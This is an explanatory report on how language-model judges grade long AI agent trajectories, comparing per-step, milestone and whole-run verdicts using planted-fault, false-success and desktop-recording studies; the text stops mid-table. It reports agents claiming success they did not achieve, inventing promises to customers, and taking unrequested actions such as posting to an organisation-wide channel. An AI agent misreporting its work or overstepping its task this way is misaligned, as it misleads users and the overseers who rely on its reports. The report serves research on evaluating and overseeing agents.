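# Grading long agent trajectories: judging each step, checking milestones, or giving one verdict at the end

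## What a judge of agent work reads and what it must decide

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a desktop, that works on a task by acting, observing the result and acting again. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt, including the actions, the observations and the agent's final reply to the user. A run can have a handful of steps or several hundred. Developers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. The judge reads some or all of the run and returns a verdict.

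A developer can set up a judge to give one verdict on the whole run, a verdict on each step, or a verdict on each item in a list of milestones or requirements. The choice matters more as runs get longer, because one wrong click in the middle can make the task fail even when the final screen looks normal.

### Where programs and people fall short

Many tests of agents use a script instead of a judge. The script opens the final web page, database or file, checks for an expected fact, and always gives the same answer for the same result. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, explain that this approach fails when a task has several valid outcomes. A correct spreadsheet may list its records in any order, and a logo may meet the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. Even for office tasks that come with a reference file, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in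 *AJ-Bench*, supplemented the scripts by inspecting every run by hand, because scripts miss edge cases. A script can also be too lenient. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, describe a check that looks for a stolen file in one location and reports nothing when the agent writes the same file under another name.

People handle such cases better, but slowly. The reviewers who checked the failed examples for AgentHorizon spent 212.5 hours on 850 desktop recordings, an average of 15 minutes each. Training an agent takes far more verdicts. *ClawTrack* (2026) selected 5,000 training examples from a pool of about 20,000 runs. Reviewing the whole pool at 15 minutes per run would take one person about 5,000 hours.

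### The view and the unit

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, defines a judge as a mapping from a *view* of the run to a verdict. The view is whatever the developer shows the judge, which may be the final reply, the last few screenshots, all the steps, or the live environment the agent worked in. Each verdict applies to a *unit*, which may be the whole run, a milestone or requirement, or a single step.

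People often conflate what a judge reads with what it must decide, because a judge of whole runs usually sees only the end of the run, while a judge of steps has to see the steps. Comparing two such judges therefore changes both things at once. Mohammadi tested them separately, using faults that leave no trace in the final reply. The score was the share of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the share of matching sound runs it flagged. When the judge read only the request and the reply, it scored zero, since nothing it read could reveal the faults. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step but still asked only about the reply, it scored +0.69, and with an instruction to check each step it reached +1.00. In that test, most of the gain came from seeing the steps and the rest from being told to check them.

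Judges of agent work differ in what they read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two established judges of web agents. The WebVoyager judge gets the agent's final answer and the screenshots (by default only the last 30, if the run has too many), but no list of actions. WebJudge gets the list of actions and the most relevant screenshots, but not the final answer, so it cannot catch false statements in that answer.

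Other judges use evidence from outside the recorded trajectory. *VeriCUA* (2026) distinguishes that record from the current screen, which a judge can capture again, and from persisted state, meaning the files, databases and settings that a screen may not show. In one case from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent was supposed to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu desktop. The screenshots the judge pulled from the run were not decisive, so it inspected the desktop directly and found that the task had failed. A judge that chooses what to inspect with tools is an *agentic judge*, while a *direct judge* gets a fixed input in a single request.

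Shi and colleagues tested whether the wider view helps. For desktop and database runs, they rebuilt the final environment and let judges explore it. For search tasks, they gave judges web tools. On average these judges beat judges that only read the record by 0.13 in F1 (a combined score between 0 and 1, worked out below). Judges with tools also take many more turns, which may explain some of the gain. Setia and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a related question, whether the agent had done harm, using the same judge model and definition of harm throughout. Of 127 real harms, a judge of the trajectory and a judge of the environment both caught 66. The environment judge alone caught another 33, the trajectory judge alone caught another 10, and both missed 18. Oddly, a single judge with access to both sources did worse than the two separate judges together. It gathered less evidence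 than the environment judge and missed more harms.

Careful reading cannot make up for a decisive fact that is missing from what the judge sees. According to *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), a method can judge exactly only when its viewpoint gives it the information it needs.

### One hotel booking, judged three ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable double room in Lisbon for three nights from 12 May, at under €150 a night. At step 14 the agent ticks the booking site's "refundable only" filter. At step 23 it switches to another neighbourhood, which reloads the results with the box unticked, and the agent continues without ticking it again. The room it opens at step 38 is marked "non-refundable" in small grey type under the price. The confirmation page at step 59 shows a Lisbon hotel, the right dates and a price under the limit, but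 nothing about cancellation. At step 60, the last step, the agent tells the user that the room is booked as requested.

A judge that gives one verdict on the whole run and reads only the reply and the confirmation page will very likely pass it, because neither contradicts the agent. If the judge sees the last 30 screenshots, it still can't see step 23, and the only evidence left is one grey line in one image. If it sees all 60 steps, it has both clues, but it has to find them among dozens of screens of competent work without any indication of where to look. A judge with access to the user's account could open the booking and read the cancellation terms, but it might not check.

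Suppose the developer writes four milestones: the agent searches for the right city and dates, sets the refundable filter, selects a room under €150, and receives a confirmation. The judge can truthfully tick all four, because the agent did set the filter at step 14 and no milestone requires it to stay set. A requirement on the end result, "the booked rate is refundable", works much better here, because the judge has to look for evidence on that one point and will find either the grey line or no support. The list still covers only what its author thought of, so every item could pass even if the agent had also signed the user up for a paid loyalty scheme.

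Judging each step gives 60 verdicts. The action at step 23 is sensible in itself, and the fault lies in the page that comes back. A judge needs the earlier steps to know that the box was ever ticked. With them, it may identify exactly where the run went wrong, which a developer needs to know to fix the agent. It may also flag a mistake that the agent corrected, such as opening the wrong calendar at step 17 and closing it at step 18. Step 23 would still be a mistake if the room at step 38 had happened to be refundable and the user had got what she wanted. Combining the 60 verdicts into one requires a further rule, and choosing that rule is a separate problem.

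### Outcome, process and the arithmetic of errors

The lucky version of the booking shows that outcome and process are separate questions. *Outcome* is whether the user's goal was achieved; Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. *Process* is how well and how properly the agent worked towards the goal. The original booking fails on outcome because of one slip in process, while the lucky version has the same slip and a good outcome.

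Whichever question it answers, a judge can go wrong in two directions. A *false acceptance* passes a run that failed, and a *false rejection* fails a run that was sound. Suppose a judge reads 100 runs, of which 40 really succeeded:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Run failed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

The judge is right on 79 of the 100 runs, an accuracy of 79%. It accepts 15 of the 60 failed runs, a false acceptance rate of 25%, and rejects 6 of the 40 successful runs, a false rejection rate of 15%. *Precision* is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, here 34 of 49, or 69%. *Recall* is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted, here 34 of 40, or 85%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.76.

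Plain accuracy flatters a lazy judge. One that rejects everything would score 60% on these runs. *Balanced accuracy* removes that advantage by averaging the accuracy on successful runs (85%) and on failed runs (75%), which gives 80% for the judge in the table and 50% for any judge that always gives the same answer. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance in another way. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them says yes:

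κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The judge accepts 49% of the runs and 40% of them actually succeeded, so chance agreement is 0.49 × 0.40 + 0.51 × 0.60 = 0.502. Kappa is then (0.79 − 0.502) / 0.498, or about 0.58, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Rosset and colleagues cite a validation of the WebVoyager judge in which it agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, for a kappa of 0.70.

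Papers differ in which answer they count as positive, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. The figures above count "success" as positive, while work on fault detection, including Mohammadi's, counts a flagged fault. In that work, recall is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and a "false positive" is a false rejection.

### When verdicts select training data

Developers often train an agent to imitate runs that a judge has accepted. A false acceptance then does much more harm than a false rejection. The developer can usually replace a usable run that was rejected, but a bad run that was accepted goes into the training set as a model of good work. An agent trained on the hotel run would learn to tell users that a room is "as requested" without checking the terms.

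The damage also grows as tasks get harder, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge in the table grades 1,000 runs, of which only 100 succeeded. It accepts 85 of the good runs and 225 of the bad ones. Precision drops from 69% to 27%, and nearly three quarters of the "successful" training data consists of failures. A strict judge with poor recall would be the better filter here, up to a point. Lù and colleagues note that rejecting valid runs also does harm, because it removes useful examples and makes the agent look weaker than it is.

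The filter should not always select for success, either. A filtering prompt in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) has the judge read complete command-line runs and keep or drop each one. It advises that final success or failure does not settle a run's training value. An honest stop at an obstacle can be worth imitating. In *ClawTrack*, models trained on the 5,000 runs with the highest process scores beat models trained on 5,000 randomly chosen runs with correct outcomes at all three model sizes tested, which is some evidence that process matters when selecting training data.

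### What carries over from mathematics

The choice between grading steps and grading results first came up for language models in mathematics, where a model writes out its reasoning line by line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on grade-school problems. The error rates were similar, at 23.5% for a model trained only on final answers and 22.3% for a model trained to imitate worked solutions. But among correctly answered problems, annotators found a faulty line in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the harder MATH problems and collected 800,000 human labels on single steps to train a reward model, which scores many candidate solutions so that the best one can be chosen. It picked a correct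 solution for 78.2% of the test problems and clearly outperformed a reward model trained on final answers. The two training sets were not comparable, but a smaller experiment with identical solutions gave the same ranking. This is partly because checking only the final answer also rewards solutions that reach it by bad reasoning.

The case for step-level judging in mathematics may not carry over to agents. Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome to align more closely in mathematics than in other domains, because a wrong step in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong.

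Agents also act on the world, so their mistakes can have effects beyond the text, unlike a wrong line of algebra. If an agent buys the right product but adds an unwanted warranty, it has wasted the user's money, and a check for the product alone will miss this.

Agents can also repair their mistakes. Uesato's annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake. Under Uesato's rule, steps 23 to 60 of the hotel run would all count as incorrect even if the agent had noticed the empty box at step 30 and ticked it again. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which filters runs for training, allows tool-use errors if the agent recovers and reaches a verified outcome. It is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that this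 has to be estimated from how the run turns out.

Finally, the environment can block an agent that does everything right. A hotel may be full, or a site may require a login that the user never supplied. Rosset and colleagues give full process credit to an agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall. They still record the outcome as a failure because the product isn't in the user's basket.

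## Planted faults at a support desk: reading the reply or checking each step

An agent can skip a required step and still deliver a normal-looking result. Testing whether a judge would notice requires runs with known faults, but finding faults in real runs by hand is slow and unreliable. Mohammadi instead took correct runs and added faults to them.

A simulated support desk handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent is a fixed script with no language model. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy for the item, checks eligibility, either issues the refund or escalates the case, and then replies. The script gets all six steps right every time. Some cases call for a full refund and some for a refund minus a restocking fee. In the rest, no refund is due, for example because the return window has closed or the order belongs to someone else.

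To plant a fault, a program edits one step of a correct run and replays the result in a fresh copy of the desk, so that every tool response reflects the edit. For example, to plant a refund issued without an eligibility check, the program deletes the check and keeps the refund. The refund tool still pays out, as a real payments system would. If the order was full-price, the customer gets the right amount and the reply is identical to the original. Whether such a run should fail is debatable, but a judge that grades the process should at least notice the missing check.

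The other five faults are:

- looking up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy;
- requesting the policy for a product code that does not exist;
- refunding the full price although a restocking fee applies;
- stopping before any refund or escalation, with a reply that promises to get back to the customer;
- adding an invented promise to the reply, such as a courier who will collect the item tomorrow.

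The full set of 400 runs has 100 clean runs and 50 with each fault. In 175 of the faulty runs, the outcome is still correct, meaning that the desk pays the right refund or escalates the case as it should. In the other 125, the fault makes the outcome wrong. Mohammadi doesn't count the text of the reply as part of the outcome, so a run with a correct refund followed by an invented promise is among the 175.

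### Subtracting the flags on clean runs

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model. When it read only the customer's request and the agent's reply, it flagged 84% of the runs with a broken outcome and 45% of the runs with an intact one. These are recall figures, with a flagged fault as the positive answer. They suggest that the judge catches most serious faults and many subtle ones.

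Two thirds of the planted faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them by reading the reply. It still flagged many of those runs, but it would have flagged them without the faults too. It flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, even though it was instructed not to treat missing steps as evidence of a failure.

Mohammadi corrects for this with *paired discrimination* (Δ), the score from the previous section. It is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean parents flagged. A clean parent is the correct run from which the program made the faulty one.

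A judge that flags everything or flags at random scores 0, and a perfect judge scores +1. For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs and 17 of their 50 clean parents. Its recall is 50%, and its Δ is 0.50 − 0.34 = +0.16.

The same subtraction shrinks the headline figures. Among the runs with a broken outcome, 84 had a parent that the judge had also read. The judge flagged 33 more of these runs than of their parents, so Δ is 33/84, or +0.393. The 167 such pairs with an intact outcome had a surplus of only 8 flags, so Δ is +0.048. The whole surplus comes from the two kinds of fault that change the reply.

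| Planted fault | Outcome | Reply | Reply-only judge: recall (Δ) | Step-checking judge: recall (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the order lookup, never reads the policy | intact | unchanged | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | intact | unchanged | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | intact in half | unchanged | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
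| Refunds the full price despite a fee | broken | unchanged | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops early | broken | changed | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise | intact | changed | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The third row is the most misleading. The judge caught 74% of skipped eligibility checks from the reply alone, but only because this fault can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge tended to flag replies that announce refunds. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, and none of the 50 clean escalations for expired windows, non-refundable items or someone else's order. When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four hidden faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero.

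### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

The same 14B model did far better when it was shown all six steps and told to check each one against the shop's procedure. It caught 86% of all faults, flagged none of the 100 clean runs, and reached a Δ of +0.829. It took about three times as long per run, 10.4 seconds compared with 3.5.

The judge made no false rejections in 100 sound runs, but that is a small sample, and the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. That would matter on a desk where faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. The judge would catch about 43 of them, but it might also flag up to 34 of the 950 sound runs, in which case nearly half of its flags would be wrong. The reply-only judge would do far worse, with only about 31 of its more than 340 flags correct.

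Those two judges differed in instruction as well as in view. The full grid behind the +0.69 and +1.00 of the previous section, for which Mohammadi published predictions beforehand, separates the two:

| View | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
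| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

The +0.69 is spread unevenly across the faults. When the judge could see every step but was asked only about the reply, it still flagged all 100 runs with a missing eligibility check or a wrong refund amount, the faults that involved money. It flagged 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups, a procedural slip with no visible consequence. For faults that do show in the reply, neither showing the judge every step nor asking it to check each one made a clear difference.

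A larger study in a hospital setting confirms the finding about what the judge sees, but not the one about how it is instructed. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 single faults, such as a drug dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check, in runs of agents that work with de-identified patient records. Six open-weight judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, read each faulty run and the clean run it was made from. When they saw only the final answer, they scored a Δ of −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged and flagged more than half of the clean runs. Adding the agent's tool calls raised Δ to +0.46, but the judges still flagged 39% of clean runs. Adding what the record system returned to each call raised Δ to +0.81 and reduced the share of clean runs flagged to 7%.

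In that study, judges with the complete run scored +0.81 when instructed to examine each step and +0.80 when instructed to give one overall assessment. The results probably differ from the support desk's because of the prompts' wording. Under Mohammadi's narrower prompt, the judge was to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. Under Ghafouri's overall prompt, the judge had to decide whether the agent had completed the task correctly *and safely*, which already encourages looking at the process. If so, a developer doesn't have to demand a verdict on every step, at least in short runs, and it may be enough not to confine the judge to the result.

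### An invented promise gets through

The step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, although the prompt had covered them twice. The shop's procedure required the reply to assert only what the observations support, and the list of possible faults included an unsupported claim in the final reply.

In one run, the reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no tool response mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and reported the run as clean with a confidence of 0.92. In 39 of its 41 misses, the judge's written reasoning discussed the reply, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. Mohammadi used four fixed sentences as promises, and eight of the judge's nine catches were of the same one, which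 promised a €10 apology voucher. The judge caught that sentence every time it appeared, but made only one catch in the 42 runs that used the other three. The +0.18 therefore depends heavily on how often the program happened to draw the voucher.

Mohammadi sampled three verdicts per run and took the majority, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The majority missed 42 invented promises, 32 of which none of the three samples had flagged. Ghafouri's judges had similar trouble with false statements, and clinical values that the agent misreported were the hardest faults for them to detect. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning lowered detection of those values by 0.18. The obvious remedy is a separate check that looks in the observations for support for each claim in the reply, but Mohammadi did not test one.

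Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller judge, had high recall but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. With the same step-checking prompt, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99% and its F1 was 0.85, roughly what any judge would get on this set by flagging everything, but its Δ was −0.01. Still, in 222 of its 297 correct flags, it named the step where the program had planted the fault.

### Sixty runs by a real agent

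Mohammadi then replaced the script with a model, Qwen2.5 14B, which handled 60 cases. A program with eight hand-written rules, together with a check of the outcome, labelled 13 of these runs as faulty, all of them early stops.

Here the step-checking judge did much worse. It flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests. The seven it missed all ended after the agent had looked up the order and sent a reply that read like a resolution, an ending the planting program never produced. It also flagged 4 of the other 47 runs. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. These runs have no clean parents, but subtracting each judge's flag rate on the other 47 runs from its rate on the faulty ones gives roughly +0.38 for the step checker and +0.46 for the reply-only judge. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank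 the two judges reliably, but the step checker no longer has a large lead.

One reason is that two thirds of the planted faults were invisible in the reply, whereas every fault that the program could find in the real runs was visible there. The labels are also incomplete, because the eight rules cannot detect a repeated lookup or an invented promise. All four of the "sound" runs that the step checker flagged contained a repeated call, so those flags may have been correct. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact order of steps. It caught all 50 planted repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that the other rules had passed. Some of those 27 may be fine, because the rule rejects any route that differs from the script.

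The support-desk numbers come from one environment and two small local models, one of which also served as the agent in the last test. Each planted run has one fault, while real agents make mistakes that lead to further mistakes. Six steps fit easily into one reading, so a perfect score on them is poor evidence that a judge would find a slip in a desktop recording of several hundred screens, the kind that AgentHorizon tests. Ghafouri's study extends the result to another field and to larger judges, using parent runs that mostly came from real agents, but its runs are also short, with at most eight rounds. The zero for hidden faults is the finding that should hold everywhere, because a judge that gets the same input for two runs cannot tell them apart.

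### When the agent claims success

The invented promises are a small-scale version of a common failure, in which an agent reports finishing a task that it has not finished. Advani (2026) calls this *false success* in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and looked for it in runs by real agents. The larger collection has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline, retail or telecom customer and a program then compares the database with the correct final state. Eight model families produced the runs, 1,730 of which failed. By Advani's labels, 616 of the failures were false successes, such as when an agent said a refund "has been processed" but the database showed none. In 753 others, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the case over. The rest were ambiguous.

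The labels come from matching phrases in the agent's last message, and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated user can also check the system's state, which may discourage false claims, though Advani rightly treats this as a guess based on one domain.

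Five language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) then judged a sample of 295 runs. Each answered whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence in that answer. Advani converted these into a suspicion score, so that "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence gives 0.9.

The metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common failures are or where the developer sets the threshold for a flag.

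The highest score any judge got was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the run without the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. Telling it to go through the run turn by turn raised that only to 0.590, and a list of the expected actions, which the agent never had, brought it to 0.632.

This result fits poorly with the one from the support desk, where a weaker model that could see the steps caught every hidden fault. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Mohammadi's judge had an eight-point procedure to check against and wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, while Advani's common prompt allowed only a single line with the verdict and the confidence. The prompts can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reason before they answer and did no better. Conversations with a simulated customer are also messier than a six-step script,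 and false successes are by definition the failures that look most like successes.

Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident language as evidence. Three of the judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs whose last message claimed completion than to runs whose last message admitted a problem. When the judges ranked false successes against honest failures, they usually rated the honest failures as more suspicious, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30. Both groups had failed, so a judge that looked only at the result should have scored about 0.5.

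People make the same mistake. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three annotators rate 150 tau2-bench conversations without knowing the outcome. Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample, so their satisfaction did not predict success. Newer language models did equally badly, with an AUROC of 0.49, when they played a shopper who saw neither the tool calls nor the task. A judge playing a supervisor, who saw the tool calls and the goal and was told to check policy and resolution, reached 0.73. That is better than anything in Advani's test, but the results are not directly comparable, because Bodhwani and colleagues counted every kind of failure, including honest ones, which are easier to spot. The supervisor also had both more information and different instructions than the shopper, so the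 effects of the two can't be separated, as in Mohammadi's first comparison.

The second collection in Advani's study cannot show whether judges can tell failed runs from successful ones, because every run in it failed. The runs come from AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate personal apps for email, payments or music, and report "success" or "fail" in a database field at the end. Advani selected 1,879 runs; the agents reported success in 1,425 and failure in 454. The judges saw only the sequence of calls for a balanced sample of 200 and had to say whether the agent had completed its task. Advani presents their best AUROC, 0.54, as another failure of judges, but the correct answer was "no" for all 200 runs, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5. Advani also reports that the judges took longer sequences of calls as a sign of completion, which would be a weakness.

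### Simple classifiers and new domains

Advani also trained simple text classifiers on tau2-bench to separate false successes from true ones. The classifiers count words and word pairs in the run and learn a weight for each. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85, far above the best judge.

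The classifier may have scored well by recognising how false successes were selected, without learning whether a claim is true. A run counts as a false success only if its last message contains a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot", but true successes did not have to pass that filter. The classifier relied most on "has been" and "successfully". To test for this problem, Advani removed the 30 most important features and, separately, trained on everything except the last message. Both changes barely affected the results. This eases the concern considerably, but the first check, and judging by its high scores the second as well, allowed runs of the same task to appear in both training and test data.

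Advani's most quotable comparison is also flawed because the classifier and the judge were evidently tested on different mixes of runs. If reviewers look at the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The share of false successes in each set can be calculated from the published precision figures, as the share of runs reviewed times precision, divided by recall. That gives 10% × 50% / 72%, or about 7%, for the classifier and 10% × 58% / 13%, or about 45%, for the judge. Where 45% of the runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of them can find at most 22% of the false successes, however good the judge is. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many. The classifier's lead in AUROC is unaffected, since that measure doesn't depend on the mix.

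Advani's results suggest that such a classifier would need new labels to work in a new domain. It scored about 0.91 on agents from a family of models it had never seen. But the words that reveal a false claim of a refund are little help in detecting a false claim of a flight change, and a classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70, close to the best judge. In telecom it scored about 0.6, though that test had only 15 false successes.

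Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. The same examples lowered the more complex one to 0.54, so even the recalibration needs testing. Someone also has to produce the labels by checking the database or reading the runs for a few hundred cases. A company with one high-volume support desk could do that once and then screen every later conversation with little further work. But an agent that does something different every day has no stable vocabulary for a classifier to learn.

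## AgentHorizon: finding one wrong detail in a long desktop recording

An agent that does something different every day needs a judge that can handle unfamiliar tasks, which for now means a language model that reads the run. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested such judges on 1,302 runs by web agents built on four models. An expert labelled each run for success, side effects and needless repetition, and twelve judges then judged each run as a whole. Lù and colleagues note in their paper on AgentHorizon that none of the judges reached 70% precision on success, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed.

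Newer judges have passed 70% precision, but many of them reject a large share of good runs. WebJudge, using OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 82.0% with fairly low recall, according to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), recent general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 had a precision of 77–89% but accepted only 35–65% of the successful runs. Precision depends heavily on how strict a judge is. Kev-4B, a small scoring model in the same comparison, accepted 88.0% of successful runs at a precision of 65.3%. When its threshold was raised to match the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell to 29.3%. On AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, GPT-5.6 with reasoning and Claude Opus led Kev-4B by only 0.03 and 0.05.

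Many web tasks are short. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that successful runs on three other web benchmarks average 8 to 14 steps. AgentHorizon, which Lù and colleagues released in October 2026, uses desktop recordings with a median length of 121 steps.

### Swapping the instructions

Mohammadi created faulty runs by editing a step, whereas Lù and colleagues kept the recordings intact and swapped the instructions. Professional annotators wrote tasks in pairs that differ in a requirement that matters for success. They then carried out both tasks without AI while software saved a screenshot and the action at each step. A recording matched with its own instruction is a candidate success, but the same recording matched with the other instruction is a failure, even though a competent person did every step on purpose.

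The 425 pairs gave 850 recordings. Reviewers kept all 850 swapped combinations as failures, but they could confirm only 523 of the 850 intended successes and dropped the other 327 because of doubts they could not resolve. That is a high loss rate for professionals carrying out tasks they had written themselves, and it suggests that a long recording is hard to certify as correct. Annotation and review took 6,077.5 hours, more than seven hours per recording, although the recordings average about 12 minutes.

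The resulting 1,373 items cover 112 applications on Windows, macOS and Linux, and most tasks use two of them. Lù and colleagues set aside 162 items for developing judges and sorted the rest by difficulty. Three open-weight models (Qwen 3.5 122B, Inkling and Kimi K2.7 Code) judged every item eight times each. Items with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 form the hard subset, which has 227 successes and 301 failures. The other 683 form the simple subset. Sorting with only one of the three models would move some items between the subsets but barely change the ranking of the judges.

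### A pentagon in place of a triangle

One failure in AgentHorizon is a 115-step recording on a Mac. The instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, made in the drawing program Inkscape and the image editor GIMP. The person in the recording draws a pentagon instead, presumably because the other instruction in the pair asked for one. They are choosing a colour at step 77, and the logo is complete by step 105. They recolour and export it as requested, but the accent is still the wrong shape.

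Drawing a pentagon is a mistake only because the request used the word "triangular". The pentagon is still visible in the final logo, but a judge has to compare it with the request to notice the error.

Lù and colleagues ran controls to find out which parts of the input a judge needs. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 98.9% of the recordings, including all 273 swapped ones in that test. This is mainly a check that the benchmark's failures look as complete as its successes, so a judge cannot spot them by an awkward ending or a clumsy click. It provides little evidence of the judge's competence, since a recording can only succeed or fail relative to a request.

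Given the instruction and only the final screenshot, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. It accepted 41% of the valid runs and 43% of the mismatched ones, so the screenshot did not help it tell them apart. Given the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots, its balanced accuracy was 57.7%. An action list may include the coordinates of a click but not which shape the click selected.

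### Why side effects go unrecognised

When a judge rejects a run, it must also name one of three types of failure. The table shows each type's share of the hard subset, excluding the development items. It also shows how often each of three judges with tools rejected the run and named the right type across the whole benchmark.

| Failure type | Meaning | In the hard subset | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.6 27B |
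|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | The main goal is not reached | 48 of 241 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.4% |
| Bad side effect | The goal is reached, but an unrequested action brings harm, cost or risk | 107 of 206 | 24.1% | 12.1% | 5.6% |
| Misunderstanding | A detail is wrong, without harm outside the task | 142 of 298 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 74.3% |

All ten judges with tools had their lowest score on side effects. These runs do everything the user asked for, so a judge that checks the request item by item finds nothing missing. It has to notice something extra, and the instruction gives little hint of what that might be. In one task with the planning tool Trello and the chat program Slack, the recording includes an unrequested post to a channel that the whole organisation reads. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. In a 195-step recording, Opus also missed the publication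 of a changelog that nobody had requested.

The low percentages overstate how many of these runs are accepted, though. GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 of the 301 failures in the hard subset. Even if all 30 were side effects, it would still have rejected about 77 of the 107 side effects there. Yet it named the type correctly for only 56 of the 232 side effects in the whole benchmark, so it must have rejected many under the wrong label. The three models used to sort runs by difficulty also seem to have found side effects and misunderstandings about equally hard to judge, since about half of the side effects ended up in the hard subset, only slightly more than the share of misunderstandings.

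The wrong label matters less than a wrong verdict to a developer who only wants to filter runs, but it matters more to one who wants to know which failures need an apology to other people and which need a quick edit.

### Reading everything or choosing what to open

Lù and colleagues tested both direct and agentic judges on the long recordings. The agentic judges worked inside a *harness*, such as OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenCode. A harness is software that runs a model in a loop and lets it call tools. These judges had to open the list of actions from disk and then decide which screenshots to look at.

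The idea that tools help has some support from earlier work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) repeats a claim from 2024 that agentic judges agree with experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for simple prompts. On AgentHorizon, the benefit depends on the model:

| Judge | Access | Valid runs accepted | Mismatched runs rejected | Balanced accuracy, hard | Balanced accuracy, simple |
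|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
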